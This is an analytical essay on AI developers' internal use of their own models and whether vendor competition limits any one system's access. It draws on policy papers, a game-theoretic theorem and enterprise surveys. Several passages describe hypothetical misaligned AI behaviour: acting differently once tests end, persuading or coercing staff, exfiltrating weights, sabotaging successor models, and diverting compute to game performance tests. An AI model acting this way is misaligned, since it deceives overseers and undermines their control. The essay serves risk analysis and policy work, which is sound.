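# Internal deployment at AI developers and the limits of market competition

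## What internal deployment is and what is in dispute

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI sell access to their AI models and also use them internally for software work, research and maintaining their computers. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), reports that a company's most capable systems typically spend weeks or months in internal use before public release, and that some may never be released.

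The dispute is over how far competition among AI developers limits what any one AI system can access. The argument for a limit is that if banks, hospitals, ministries and shops divide their AI work among several rival suppliers, which is called vendor fragmentation, no one system gains access to most of the economy. This supposed ceiling is called the vendor-competition limit. The reply is that customers can divide up only their own work. A developer does not need to persuade customers or outbid rivals to use its own model on its own code, data and computers, so it may give that model access to the whole company, however evenly outside customers spread their work.

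The two claims are compatible, since five suppliers could split the market equally while each uses a single model almost everywhere inside its own company. The dispute is about how much protection the division of customers among suppliers offers in that case, and whether anything else makes up the shortfall.

A model is a trained program that produces text, code or images, and an AI system is a model together with the software and permissions around it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as running code, to carry out multi-step tasks with little step-by-step direction. For example, an agent asked about a program that keeps crashing may change the program and run it again, whereas a chatbot would give the user an explanation to act on.

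### Where internal deployment begins and ends

The usual definition comes from *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer that Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published in April 2025. Internal deployment makes a system "available for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization", while external deployment makes it available to customers, partners or the public. By this definition, Anthropic deployed its model Claude Mythos Preview externally when it gave a small set of cybersecurity partners access in April 2026, though the general public could not use it. The literature does not use "deployment" consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) equates deployment decisions with decisions to release a system, but a little later says that the most advanced systems often go through internal deployment first.

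Internal deployment also differs from development. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) distinguish the two by whether the tool is operational. Once it is, it performs tasks and produces value, though only for the organisation that made it. Testing differs from both because its purpose is to learn how the system behaves, whereas an employee uses the system to get work done.

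In practice, building, testing and internal use can overlap before a model is released, as they did with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary whose latest version dates from May 2026, quotes Anthropic's account. Late in training, the company "deployed several snapshots" of the model, which are copies saved at different points in training, for "provisional internal use and evaluation". Internal use broadened over time. The model was therefore being trained, tested and used during the same period, so it makes little sense to look for the day on which development ended and internal deployment began.

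This vagueness complicates both regulation and measurement. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development that precede a system's entry into service. Pistillo reads the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, including internal deployment, and adds that nobody yet knows exactly which activities it covers. A snapshot that staff already rely on for their work is a borderline case. It is also unclear when to start counting how long a developer keeps a model to itself. The workable definition of internal lead time is the time between a model's first regular use inside its developer and its release to outsiders. The released model may differ somewhat from the one staff first used, because internal systems, as Kwon and Casper point out, face no market pressure for fixed versions and can change continuously.

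Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject the word "exclusively" and define an internally deployed model by whether it performs "privileged tasks", meaning tasks that materially shape the developer's research, development or operational infrastructure. Their list includes AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems. They prefer the term "unreleased model" for a model that only its developer can use.

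They have a point, and it bears directly on the dispute about competition. A developer keeps using a model internally after putting it on sale, and does not reduce the model's permissions there to those a customer would grant. Still, Apollo's definition is the common one, and it covers the period when outsiders have the least chance to examine a model. "Internal use" is the handier phrase for a developer's use of its own models, whether or not they are on sale. Delaney and colleagues use it in roughly that way, counting both unreleased models and released ones that run inside the company with enhanced capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters.

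### Breadth and depth of access

Access means the data, code, computing power and systems that an AI system can read, change or run. Its breadth is the number of organisations the system works in, and its depth is how much the system may do within one of them. People who argue about access are often measuring different dimensions. A courier who delivers to every office in a city has broad access but gets no further than the reception desks. The caretaker of a single block of flats has deep access, with keys to every flat, the boiler room and the alarm, but only in that building.

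AI systems can likewise differ in their permissions and safeguards even when the underlying model is the same. Kwon and Casper contrast a chatbot for outside customers, which cannot run code on the company's servers or alter its live systems, with an internal research system that might do both. They list permissions that a developer can give an internal system, including reading the company's private code, writing to experimental code, starting training runs and working with other AI systems. They add that staff may be able to rewrite the system's standing instructions, whereas an ordinary customer has access only through a fixed and metered interface.

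Internal deployment need not be deep. Pistillo calls it an umbrella term that covers help with personnel or legal matters as well as research. It also covers different degrees of autonomy, from small, self-contained projects to a future in which AI systems carry out large parts of a company's work by themselves. A model that drafts letters for its developer's lawyers is hardly more deeply deployed than it would be at any law firm. Deployment at an outside company can also be deep, if the company gives an agent access to its accounts, code and servers.

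Breadth and depth depend on different decisions. Fragmentation among vendors limits breadth, because a customer who hires one supplier for a task does not hire the others for it. Each organisation decides depth for itself, and a developer is deciding about a model that it built, knows better than any outsider, and stands to gain from directly.

### Why access bears on risk

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it can do harm only through what it can access. Misalignment is distinct from error and misuse. An agent that writes faulty code because the task was too hard has made an error, and Delaney and colleagues separate such failures from misbehaviour, in which the model works towards goals contrary to the developer's. Misuse occurs when an employee uses an obedient system for a harmful purpose. Deep access makes errors and misuse worse too, but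 the argument about competition mainly concerns misalignment, because there the system's own aims are the problem.

In Delaney and colleagues' framework, harm of this kind requires means, motive and opportunity. Means is capability, including the capability to act unnoticed. Motive is the model's inclination to cause harm. Opportunity is the chance to cause it undetected, given the model's permissions and the monitoring and other safeguards in place. A limit on access, whether from the market or elsewhere, reduces opportunity. It can therefore help even when nobody can establish whether a model is misaligned, which is the usual situation because a model may behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

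This protection is imperfect because a system's reach can exceed the permissions its developer meant to give it, and it extends to people as well as machines. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists persuading or coercing human supporters among the things a misaligned agent might attempt from inside a company in its January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Delaney and colleagues think controls alone would be a fragile defence against a powerful misaligned model.

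An agent inside a developer may work close to the model's weights, the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of it elsewhere. In an essay, METR names the removal of those weights from the company's hardware as one danger and sabotage of further AI research as another. More broadly, METR argues that tests before public release come too late for harm that arises while the developer is still training a model or already using it. Those tests suit a product like a car, where the danger falls mainly on the buyer.

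The effects that could spread furthest come through successor models, which are later models whose code, data, training or testing an earlier model helped to produce. Such models already exist. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". If the earlier model were misaligned, it might corrupt the later model's training data or tests, and the developer would then release the damaged model to customers. IAPS's 2025 report *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* calls this "successor sabotage" and treats it as a possibility for more advanced future models.

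The argument concerns how much a developer's model could reach if it were misaligned, and whether competition would have reduced that reach. It does not assume that any present model is misaligned, just as a bank can limit who may open the vault while trusting all its cashiers. How dangerous present models are is a separate question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, adopts the International AI Safety Report's judgement that current capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control. It defines loss of control as advanced AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. That judgement is about capability and leaves open whether any model has the motive. Delaney and colleagues consider arguments based on a lack of capability the most likely to stop holding as models improve.

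### Four questions

People who accept every definition above can still disagree about the vendor-competition limit, and their disagreement comes down to four questions.

The significance of internal deployment depends on how early and how heavily developers use their own best models. If staff and customers received a new model on the same day, and staff used it lightly, internal use would add little to what the market already exposes. It would add more if staff used the model heavily and long before customers had access. Delaney and colleagues estimate, for example, that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

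One dispute is whether a misaligned system's access inside one company matters while other companies use different models. One developer is a tiny fraction of all organisations. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment is nonetheless upstream of external deployment, because what a developer does with its models internally shapes which systems everyone else receives and when. A defender of the market can reply that customers could still turn to rival suppliers' models, which the misaligned system did not help build.

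Competition may indirectly encourage either caution or risk in internal use. Customers have no say over a developer's internal permissions, but they can leave a supplier whose model has caused damage inside the company, and a developer that expects this has a reason to be careful. Competition could equally push developers to give their models deeper access. Kwon and Casper hold that automating scarce expertise, including AI development, brings advantages too valuable for competing firms to forgo. Delaney and colleagues add that a firm may grow reluctant to release a model that speeds up AI research, for fear of helping its competitors, in which case competition would lengthen the internal lead time.

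If competition does not limit internal access, other possible limits include law, inspection by outsiders, and the developer's own permissions and monitoring. All of these are hard to assess from outside the company. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors can examine a product on sale, but Kwon and Casper observe that outsiders learn about an internal system only what the company chooses to disclose. A regulator or auditor who wants to check how far a model's access extends must either rely on the developer's account or have the power to demand more information.

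## The case that competition between vendors limits any one AI system

The case for a market limit is that each organisation chooses its own AI suppliers and uses a system only if someone there approves it. To reach most of the economy, one system would have to be chosen in many thousands of separate decisions, most of them against competitors.

### How the limit would work

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent from one supplier to schedule its operating theatres. The agent needs the theatre calendar and the staff rota but not the payroll, so a careful IT department gives it access to only the first two. Security engineers call this the principle of least authority, which means that each part of a system gets only the power its task needs. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay written for the Foresight Institute, which funds research on decentralised AI, gives the example of seL4, a small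 operating-system core. A program running on seL4 can reach a region of memory only if it holds explicit permission for that region, so an attacker who takes control of one program gains little else.

The hospital may hire a second supplier to draft letters and a third to maintain its billing software. Each system then has access to only part of the hospital's operations, and staff can use one supplier's model to check the work of another's. If the scheduling agent starts booking theatres that no surgeon asked for, the hospital can cancel the contract and switch to another supplier. The risk of losing the contract gives the supplier a reason to prevent such misbehaviour.

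A buyer's threat to leave a vendor works only once somebody has noticed a problem, and a misaligned system may behave well whenever people are watching. Dividing work among vendors protects the buyer even when nobody has noticed a problem, because a scheduling agent with hidden aims still cannot access the payroll. It also requires no regulator. The best version of the case therefore rests mainly on this division, with the threat of leaving as an additional protection.

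However, when companies use several suppliers, each supplier gains access to more companies. With five equally large suppliers and a thousand companies, each supplier works in 200 companies if every company uses one supplier, and in 600 if every company uses three. In the second case, each supplier does a smaller part of the work in any given company, so its access there is probably less deep. This trade-off is favorable if harm grows with the amount of work a system handles, but unfavorable if a misaligned system needs only a little access to each company.

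### What buyers do

Large companies use several AI products. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, report a survey of 100 executives for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that, as the article discloses, invests in OpenAI. All were vice-presidents or above at companies in the Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest public companies. Of those surveyed, 81% were testing or running at least three model families, compared with 68% in the previous year's figures. The respondents came from a research company's database and were not a random sample, and Wang and colleagues warn that they may over-represent companies further along with AI.

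Datadog sells software for monitoring other software, so its figures come from records of what its customers' programs do, not from executives' memories. Its April 2026 press release, *AI Is Hitting Operational Limits as Companies Rush to Scale*, puts the share of companies using three or more models at 69%. The full report, *State of AI Engineering*, gives "more than 70%", a difference too small to matter. Datadog acknowledges that its customers rely more on cloud services than companies in general do. It also has a commercial interest in the finding, since companies that use many models have more need of monitoring.

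The most recent figures come from Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). The polling company surveyed 3,003 American business decision makers between 21 and 24 July. Among the 500 at companies with at least 5,000 employees, 27% said their company had a single primary platform for everyone, and roughly half said it had a short list of approved tools. Over the previous year, 44% of these companies had added a platform and 5% had reduced the number they used.

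None of these headline figures counts suppliers. Datadog counts models, so a company that uses three versions of OpenAI's GPT is included even if OpenAI is its only supplier. Wang and colleagues count model families, but they also use that phrase for successive generations of OpenAI's models, so the same problem may affect their 81%. Morning Consult counts branded platforms. Wang and colleagues' figures for individual developers are better evidence of overlap. Of the companies surveyed, 78% had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, so at least 22% had both.

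None of the surveys measured the permissions that companies give AI agents. Morning Consult found that 75% of decision makers at the largest companies call security, privacy and data handling very important when they choose a platform. A buyer with that priority may well restrict what an agent can read, but it may also accept a contractual promise of confidentiality and give the agent access to every database it owns.

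36% of the largest companies told Morning Consult that they may replace a primary platform within a year. Among those that had already changed their set-up, 48% gave security, privacy or data governance as a major reason. The threat to leave is therefore credible, though companies leave less often than they say they might. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, was still the most common model in Datadog's records for March 2026, and Wang and colleagues report that switching costs are rising. Companies usually add a new system and keep the old one, which reduces the old system's share of the work but leaves its permissions in place.

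Spending is also becoming concentrated among a few suppliers. Wang and colleagues describe an "emerging oligopoly" and estimate that OpenAI receives about 56% of what the surveyed companies spend on models, with Anthropic and Google taking share from it. Datadog's records show a similar shift among Datadog customers, with OpenAI's share falling from 75% to 63% in a year while Google's rose by 20 percentage points and Anthropic's by 23.

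OpenAI's loss of share only slightly supports the case that competition limits any one AI system, because the number of Datadog customers using its models more than doubled in the same year. The companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed had raised their average spending on language models from about $4.5 million to about $7 million in two years, and expected it to reach $11.6 million within another year. Vendor fragmentation caps a supplier's share of the market, but when the market is growing this fast, a supplier can lose share and still gain access to more organisations and more of their work. Spending is also only a rough guide to access, because a cheap model with an administrator's password can reach more of an organisation's systems than an expensive one that writes marketing copy.

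### The wider argument for many AI systems

A market with a few large suppliers also worries people who aren't focused on permissions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who can work at the frontier and what research is allowed. A new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, and universities can hardly get access to systems built on their own discoveries. He proposes a research commons funded by governments, philanthropists and companies. It would have enough computing power for work at the frontier, but a smaller budget than the largest developers have.

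Konwinski argues that AI will be safer if more researchers have access, because they will find more mistakes. He does not claim that rivalry among vendors keeps any one system's permissions small, and part of his argument weakens that claim. He writes that there is no "truly competitive market" if scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a few secretive laboratories. He also describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade some answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers protested. The episode supports both sides of the argument about customers leaving a vendor, because public criticism changed the vendor's conduct, but a customer who had not read about the policy might never have known why the answers got worse.

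*Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes the more modest claim that multipolar scenarios, which have many powerful AI systems and organisations, deserve more attention than they get. It expressly declines to argue that they are better or more likely than unipolar scenarios, which have a single dominant system or controller. The essay lists dangers in both. A single controller might impose one set of values permanently or attract ruthless people to its leadership, and it would probably test its systems less thoroughly than many rivals could together. Among many powerful actors, dangerous technology might spread, one actor might attempt a takeover, or all might end up worse off because each pursued its own interest.

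The essay comes closest to arguing that competition between vendors limits any one AI system when it warns about single points of failure and praises least authority. It presents avoiding single points of failure and applying least authority as goals to design for and fund. Neither the essay nor Konwinski claims that customers would achieve these goals simply by choosing between vendors. Both mainly argue against concentrated power.

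### A theorem about competing vendors

The most careful argument that competition itself can protect a user is mathematical. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who takes advice from several AI providers, none of whose aims match hers. In one example, a doctor consults AI advisers from drug manufacturers. Each manufacturer wants the patient to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

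In the model, a user called Alice must choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *y*, as a doctor chooses a treatment without being sure of the disease. Her utility u_A(a, y) measures how well the action turns out for her, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each of *k* providers has a utility U_i(a, y) that also depends on what Alice does. Each provider first commits to a rule for how its model will answer any message, much as a company does when it releases a trained model. In the version closest to ordinary purchasing, Alice then evaluates the models, picks the one that serves her best, consults it and acts.

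The theorem requires that some mixture of the providers' aims come close to Alice's. Formally, there must be non-negative weights w_i that add up to 1, a constant *c* and a small error ε such that, for every action and every state,

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon .$$

No single provider's values have to be close to the user's. Suppose two manufacturers each make one drug, and every treatment uses one of the two. Each manufacturer values a treatment by its benefit to the patient, plus a bonus of 0.2 if the drug is its own. Averaging the two valuations gives every treatment the same bonus of 0.1. The constant removes that bonus, so ε is zero even though both manufacturers are biased.

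Collina and colleagues prove that Alice then does nearly as well as she would with a provider whose aims exactly matched hers. If U* is her expected utility with that ideal provider, she gets at least U* − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium, that is, whenever no provider could gain by changing only its own rule.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose Alice got less than U* − 2ε. Any provider could then win her business by adopting the ideal provider's rule. In equilibrium no provider wants to do this, so each must like the present outcome at least as much as the one in which Alice receives ideal advice. The weighted mixture of their utilities must therefore be at least as high in the present outcome. In each outcome, that mixture is within ε of Alice's utility, up to the constant, so she can be at most 2ε worse off than with ideal advice, which contradicts the assumption. In the drug example,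 if the first manufacturer's model always recommends its own drug, the second manufacturer gains by offering honest advice, because honest advice will sometimes favour the second drug.

Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small invented markets with three to five states, three to nine actions and at most six providers. Alice's utility never fell below the predicted minimum, though it sometimes equalled it. In most cases, adding a second provider was enough to bring a significant improvement, which is encouraging for markets with few suppliers. The results agree with the theorem, but the games are much simpler than any real purchase, and Collina and colleagues call the experiments simple and stylised.

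The proof depends on a user who can choose. Providers compete for Alice's business only because she is free to choose between them, and a developer deciding how to use its own model is not in her position. Alice must also choose well. In the model, she knows how each system will behave before she picks one, but a real buyer sees a trial period, during which a misaligned system may behave better than it will later. Vendors may also learn to please buyers without serving their interests. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports experiments in which optimising language models for market success produced misalignment, and notes that the public is usually harmed by deceptive sales pitches and disinformation.

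The model also assumes that providers can only talk and that only Alice acts, a restriction that matters more for the question of access. An agent that can change files on a company's servers does not have to persuade her of anything. The theorem is therefore good evidence that competition can improve the advice people get from biased systems, but it does not show that competition limits what a system may read or change.

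### Weaknesses that vendors share

The condition about mixtures fails when the providers' faults all point the same way. Collina and colleagues suggest that a good mixture could arise by chance: every developer aims at the user's interests and misses, and the misses cancel out. They prove that this works, with a probability of failure below δ, if the errors are independent and the number of providers satisfies

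$$k > \frac{\ln(2|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{Y}|) - \ln \delta}{2\varepsilon^2},$$

where |A| and |Y| are the numbers of actions and states. For ten actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires 415 providers. It is a cautious formula, and a well-chosen mixture may need far fewer. With five providers, though, it guarantees an ε of only about 0.9, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is no guarantee at all.

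Providers' errors are also probably not independent, because developers train their models on much of the same text, with similar methods. If any two providers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error across k providers is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of a single provider. With a correlation of 0.5, using five providers still leaves 60% of the variance, and adding more can't bring it below 50%.

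The experiments on this point are inconclusive. Collina and colleagues had a language model judge 1,000 ethical scenarios under 100 differently worded instructions, and treated each wording as a separate provider. The best weighted mixture had about 52% less squared error than the best single wording. But all 100 "providers" were the same OpenAI model, so the result is weak evidence of how much the faults of rival developers' models differ. A second test was closer to a real market. It compared the answers of nine language models with those of people who had responded to American opinion polls. A mixture again generally matched a person's answers better than the best single model did, but agreeing with people on survey questions is different from behaving trustworthily inside a company's computer systems.

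All vendors share some biases because they sell the same kind of thing. Every vendor earns more when customers hand over more work, and wider permissions usually make more work possible. Suppose that all of them overvalue wide access by between 0 and 0.3, depending on what the customer does. Every weighted average then contains the same bias. The best constant reduces ε only to 0.15, so the theorem allows Alice to lose as much as 0.3. Competition cancels the preference for one drug over another because the manufacturers want different things. It has much less effect on a bias that all the sellers share, although one of them might still win cautious customers by advertising restraint.

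*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that pursue their own goals. Pinter is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, but the paper gives his own views. In the model, each firm's agent divides computing capacity between the work its owner wants and an unauthorised task, such as passing performance tests without doing the job. The agent values the firm's profit as well as its score on the unauthorised task. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful AI earns more. Further diversion then sacrifices more profit, which restrains the agent even if no customer has noticed the diversion.

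The restraint weakens when diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm at once. Such a loss reduces profits but does not affect the agent's test score, so the unauthorised task becomes relatively more attractive. The economy can then settle into either low or high diversion. Pinter asked frontier language models for plausible parameter values, and their central estimates implied relatively low diversion for now. Because these values are guesses, they illustrate the theory but do not test it. The restraint disappears if the agent does not care about profit at all.

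### One model inside many products

Several products can also run on the same model. Wang and colleagues found that 65% of the surveyed companies preferred AI products from established software suppliers when these were available, and that companies were moving towards ready-made applications for most uses. Morning Consult lists Microsoft Copilot, in use or approved at 73% of the largest companies, separately from OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, at 44%, although Microsoft launched Copilot on OpenAI's models. A company with both products appears in the survey as a user of two platforms, even if both run mostly on one developer's models.

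Products built on the same model still have separate permissions. A copy of a model in a bank's help desk cannot open a hospital's operating theatre calendar just because another copy schedules the operations. But the copies share whatever tendencies the developer trained into them, so a misaligned model could bring the same fault to every product built on it. Pinter considers the more extreme case of a common controller that directs AI agents at many firms, and finds that putting more firms under it can either raise or lower diversion. The controller gains from diversion through lower wage bills, but its own firms also suffer more of the common losses.

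The competition theorem can also fail when each provider serves everyone with the same model. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users with different aims. A version of the guarantee holds for every user if providers can tailor a model to each one. But when each provider must offer one model to everyone, there are equilibria in which no user learns anything useful, because a provider may withhold information from all its users to stop some of them acting on it. The guarantee returns under some further assumptions and a stronger condition, that the aims of some providers are themselves close to mixtures of their users' aims. Even then, one new user with different preferences can break it.

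A gateway, software that passes requests to whichever model a company selects, makes it easier to change suppliers, and Datadog recommends using one. It helps only with models the company calls directly. The maker of a bought application usually chooses its model, so a buyer who wants independent suppliers has to find out which developer's model each product runs on.

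## The case that a developer's own use escapes that limit

The choices by which customers limit an AI system's access do not arise when a developer uses its own model, because the developer buys from nobody. The argument that internal use escapes the vendor-competition limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer's most capable model exists inside the company before outsiders can use it.
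2. Managers at the company decide what the model may access there, and no sale takes place.
3. Vendor fragmentation limits a system's access only through the choices of buyers.
4. Vendor fragmentation therefore sets no ceiling on the access that a developer's model can have inside that developer.

The claim about timing comes from Apollo Research's primer *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which predicts that the most advanced systems "will first exist internal to the AI company developing them". There, Stix and colleagues also call decisions about an internal system's permissions strategic, which supports the claim about managers. That claim also applies the economist Ronald Coase's distinction in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) between resources that move through market exchange and those that move on a manager's orders.

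The claim about buyers follows from the meaning of vendor fragmentation. Kwon and Casper come close to it when they write that internal systems lack outside market pressures, but they use this point to explain why such systems can change continuously, not how much they may access. The conclusion is an inference from these works, none of which states it in these words.

### Early use and unreleased models

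The claim about timing is trivially true in one sense, because a company cannot sell a model before it exists. It matters when staff rely on the model before anyone outside can use it. Some later disclosures fit the forecast that Stix and colleagues made in April 2025. For example, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic said in August 2026 that it made heavy internal use of a model it had no current plans to release.

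However, a developer's best model is sometimes one it has released. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, as its most capable model and the one it used most internally.

The conclusion still holds in such cases because it depends only on the claims about managers and buyers. If a developer released every model on the day its staff first used it, managers would still decide how much access the model had within the company. Use before release makes that access more worrying, because outsiders may have nothing as capable with which to check the model's work.

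Keeping a model off the market reduces the breadth of its access among customers to zero, but need not change the depth of its access inside the developer. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported in November that staff at both companies had such fears, relying largely on unnamed sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of that report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. This is true whether or not the employees' fears are justified, because a model that nobody can buy may still run code on its developer's computers.

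### Allocation by market and by management

Coase wanted to explain why firms exist. Economists of his day described prices as coordinating the economy without a central plan. In their account, when one industry pays more for a certain kind of labour, workers move there until the difference disappears. Coase pointed out that this fails inside a firm, where a workman changes departments "because he is ordered to do so". He borrowed the economist D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power in this ocean of unconscious co-operation".

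His explanation was that using a market is costly, because buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long-term contract avoids some of this cost, but the buyer often can't foresee what work will be needed, so the contract sets limits on what the buyer may ask and leaves the details for later. In employment, for example, a worker agrees to follow an employer's directions within certain limits, and this one agreement replaces a series of separate bargains.

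A customer's use of an AI agent differs from a developer's in the same way. Suppose a hospital wants its scheduling agent to read the payroll as well. It may have to study the supplier's security practices, amend a contract and connect two systems that belong to different organisations. When an AI company wants its own agent to read the records of a training run, a manager can approve the change. The manager may compare the agent with a rival's product first, but does not have to. Internal access is therefore easier to widen, and the company can widen it in small steps without negotiating.

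The comparison with employment is imperfect, because a worker's contract limits what an employer may demand, and the worker can resign. An AI model has no contract, so the limits on its work come from the developer's own rules and technical controls, and from any legal requirements.

Coase also recognised that firms differ in how far they replace prices with orders. The managers of a department store may assign floor space to each section, or they may let the sections bid for it. An AI developer could likewise make its research teams bid for computing time. But those teams would still answer to the same management, and what their agents could read or change would not depend on the number of rival vendors outside the firm.

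He also noticed that governments often treat a purchase differently from the same activity inside a firm. A sales tax falls on goods that one company buys from another, but not on goods a company makes for itself, so it encourages firms to do more of their own work. A safety rule that applied only when a developer sold a model could similarly encourage internal use.

None of this shows that managers choose to give a model deep access, and they might give it very little. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that far less is known about how developers make internal deployment decisions than about their external releases. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which internal uses they prohibit, such as releasing code into live systems without human approval, giving a model unsupervised access to customer data, or letting a model change its own weights. A developer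 that banned all three would have a much narrower internal deployment than one that banned none, even if the two had equal market shares.

### An invented market with five or ten vendors

Suppose five vendors of equal size, each of which develops its own model, serve 100 outside customers with the same amount of work for AI agents. Each vendor's system does 20% of that work overall, whether each customer hires one vendor or divides its work among several. If five more vendors enter and the ten share the market equally, each system's overall share falls to 10%.

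Suppose also that every developer gives its own model 95% of the agent work inside the company. New vendors then change a model's share of the work outside its developer but not its share inside.

| | Five vendors | Ten vendors |
|---|---:|---:|
| One system's share of outside customers' agent work | 20% | 10% |
| The same system's share of agent work inside its developer | 95% | 95% |
| Developers whose own model has such internal access | 5 | 10 |

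A developer's internal use would hardly change its system's share of agent work across the whole economy. If each developer has as much agent work as one customer, the economy with five vendors contains 105 units of work. One vendor's system does 20 units for customers and 0.95 of its developer's own 1 unit, which is 20.0% of the total. If the developer gave its model no internal work, the share would be 19.0%.

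The number of developers with deeply deployed models doubles, and this has consequences for risk. Suppose that each developer's model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. The expected number of customers whose work a misaligned model does is then the same in both markets:

$$5 \times 0.05 \times 20 = 10 \times 0.05 \times 10 = 5 .$$

If customers divide their work, the figure is equivalent to five customers' work. Fragmentation does halve the amount of outside work that any one faulty model handles, from 20 customers' worth to 10. But it also raises the expected number of developers with a misaligned model in deep internal use from 0.25 to 0.5. If the faults are independent, the chance that at least one developer has such a model rises from about 23% to about 40%.

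These figures are based on the assumption that small and large developers are equally careful. Smaller developers might spend less on safety, which would make fragmentation look worse, or they might make less dangerous models, which would make it look better. Shared training methods would also make the faults less independent. That would lower the chance that at least one developer has a misaligned model, but raise the chance that several have one at the same time.

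There can also be more vendors than developers. A software company that resells a developer's model gives customers one more supplier but does not add a company that trains its own frontier model and uses it internally.

A developer may even have no customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which was founded to make a single product, a safe AI system far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that the systems it builds before that product will very likely stay inside the company. If they are right, such a system could be used throughout the company while having no market share.

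### Why managers may grant deep access

The argument so far shows only that managers can give a model deep access. Stix and colleagues offer reasons why managers might want to. They group the permissions an internal system could hold into access, write and execute permissions, though they admit this division is imprecise.

Access permission, which is roughly permission to read, lets an AI system see the company's code and research and use its computing power. A system that reviews code, for instance, may see closely guarded algorithms and the software that monitors AI systems. Write permission lets it create new code, including code for training later models. Execute permission lets it change datasets, direct other agents, or add that code to the company's shared repository without waiting for a person.

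A system may need several of these permissions to do one job. An automated researcher would need computing power to run experiments, software to analyse the results and internet access to read new papers. Combining permissions also makes sabotage possible. An agent that can read the training code might learn a secret, and if it can also change and run the code, it might alter a successor model. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that internal systems could hold such permissions over their own weights, training and oversight, or over those of their successors.

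Developers' main economic reason for granting this access is that AI researchers are their scarcest and most valuable workers, so a system that could do the same work would be unusually profitable to use internally. Stix and colleagues imagine a company going from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Income from selling AI might then seem small beside the gains from using it. They write that wider permissions let a capable system do harder tasks but also increase the risk and make the system harder to oversee.

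Stix and colleagues also expect weaker safeguards on models used internally. Safeguards often make a system less useful, and a developer has less reason to accept that loss when no customer will judge the product. Companies have already experimented internally with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones that a public model would refuse.

Evidence that internal models refuse fewer requests does not show that they have broader access, because refusal training is separate from permissions. A developer could remove the refusals from a research model and still keep it on a computer with no connection to anything important. Refusal training mainly protects against misuse by the people who give the model instructions. Limited permissions and close monitoring matter more for containing a misaligned model.

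Much of this account was conjecture when Stix and colleagues published it. They called their comparison of internal and external systems "speculative" and wrote that no public evidence supported claims about the permissions internal systems had. The automated researcher with many permissions was a prediction. Developers were already using helpful-only models and having people review AI-written code. Stix and colleagues called human review the best practice at the time, but thought the volume of code might eventually exceed what people could review.

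Some later evidence supports parts of this argument. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic gave a copy of its model Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code so that the model could review one of the company's risk reports. This documents broad read access, but only for one task, and it does not establish that the model could change what it read. In April 2026, Anthropic reported using Claude Mythos Preview heavily within the company for coding, generating data and other agent work. Coding normally involves writing files, but the description doesn't specify which files or who approved the changes.

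Anthropic's system card for that model, which describes its tests and behaviour, makes a point close to Stix and colleagues' argument about incentives. As quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, it says that people can usually get more done by giving capable models more autonomy and more powerful tools, and that this gives users "a natural incentive" to supervise the models less closely. The incentive applies to customers as well as developers.

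Kwon and Casper compared the two kinds of deployment more systematically in January 2026. The table gives the parts of their comparison most relevant to access and to pressure from outsiders.

| | External deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions | Fewer safeguards, including some helpful-only models |
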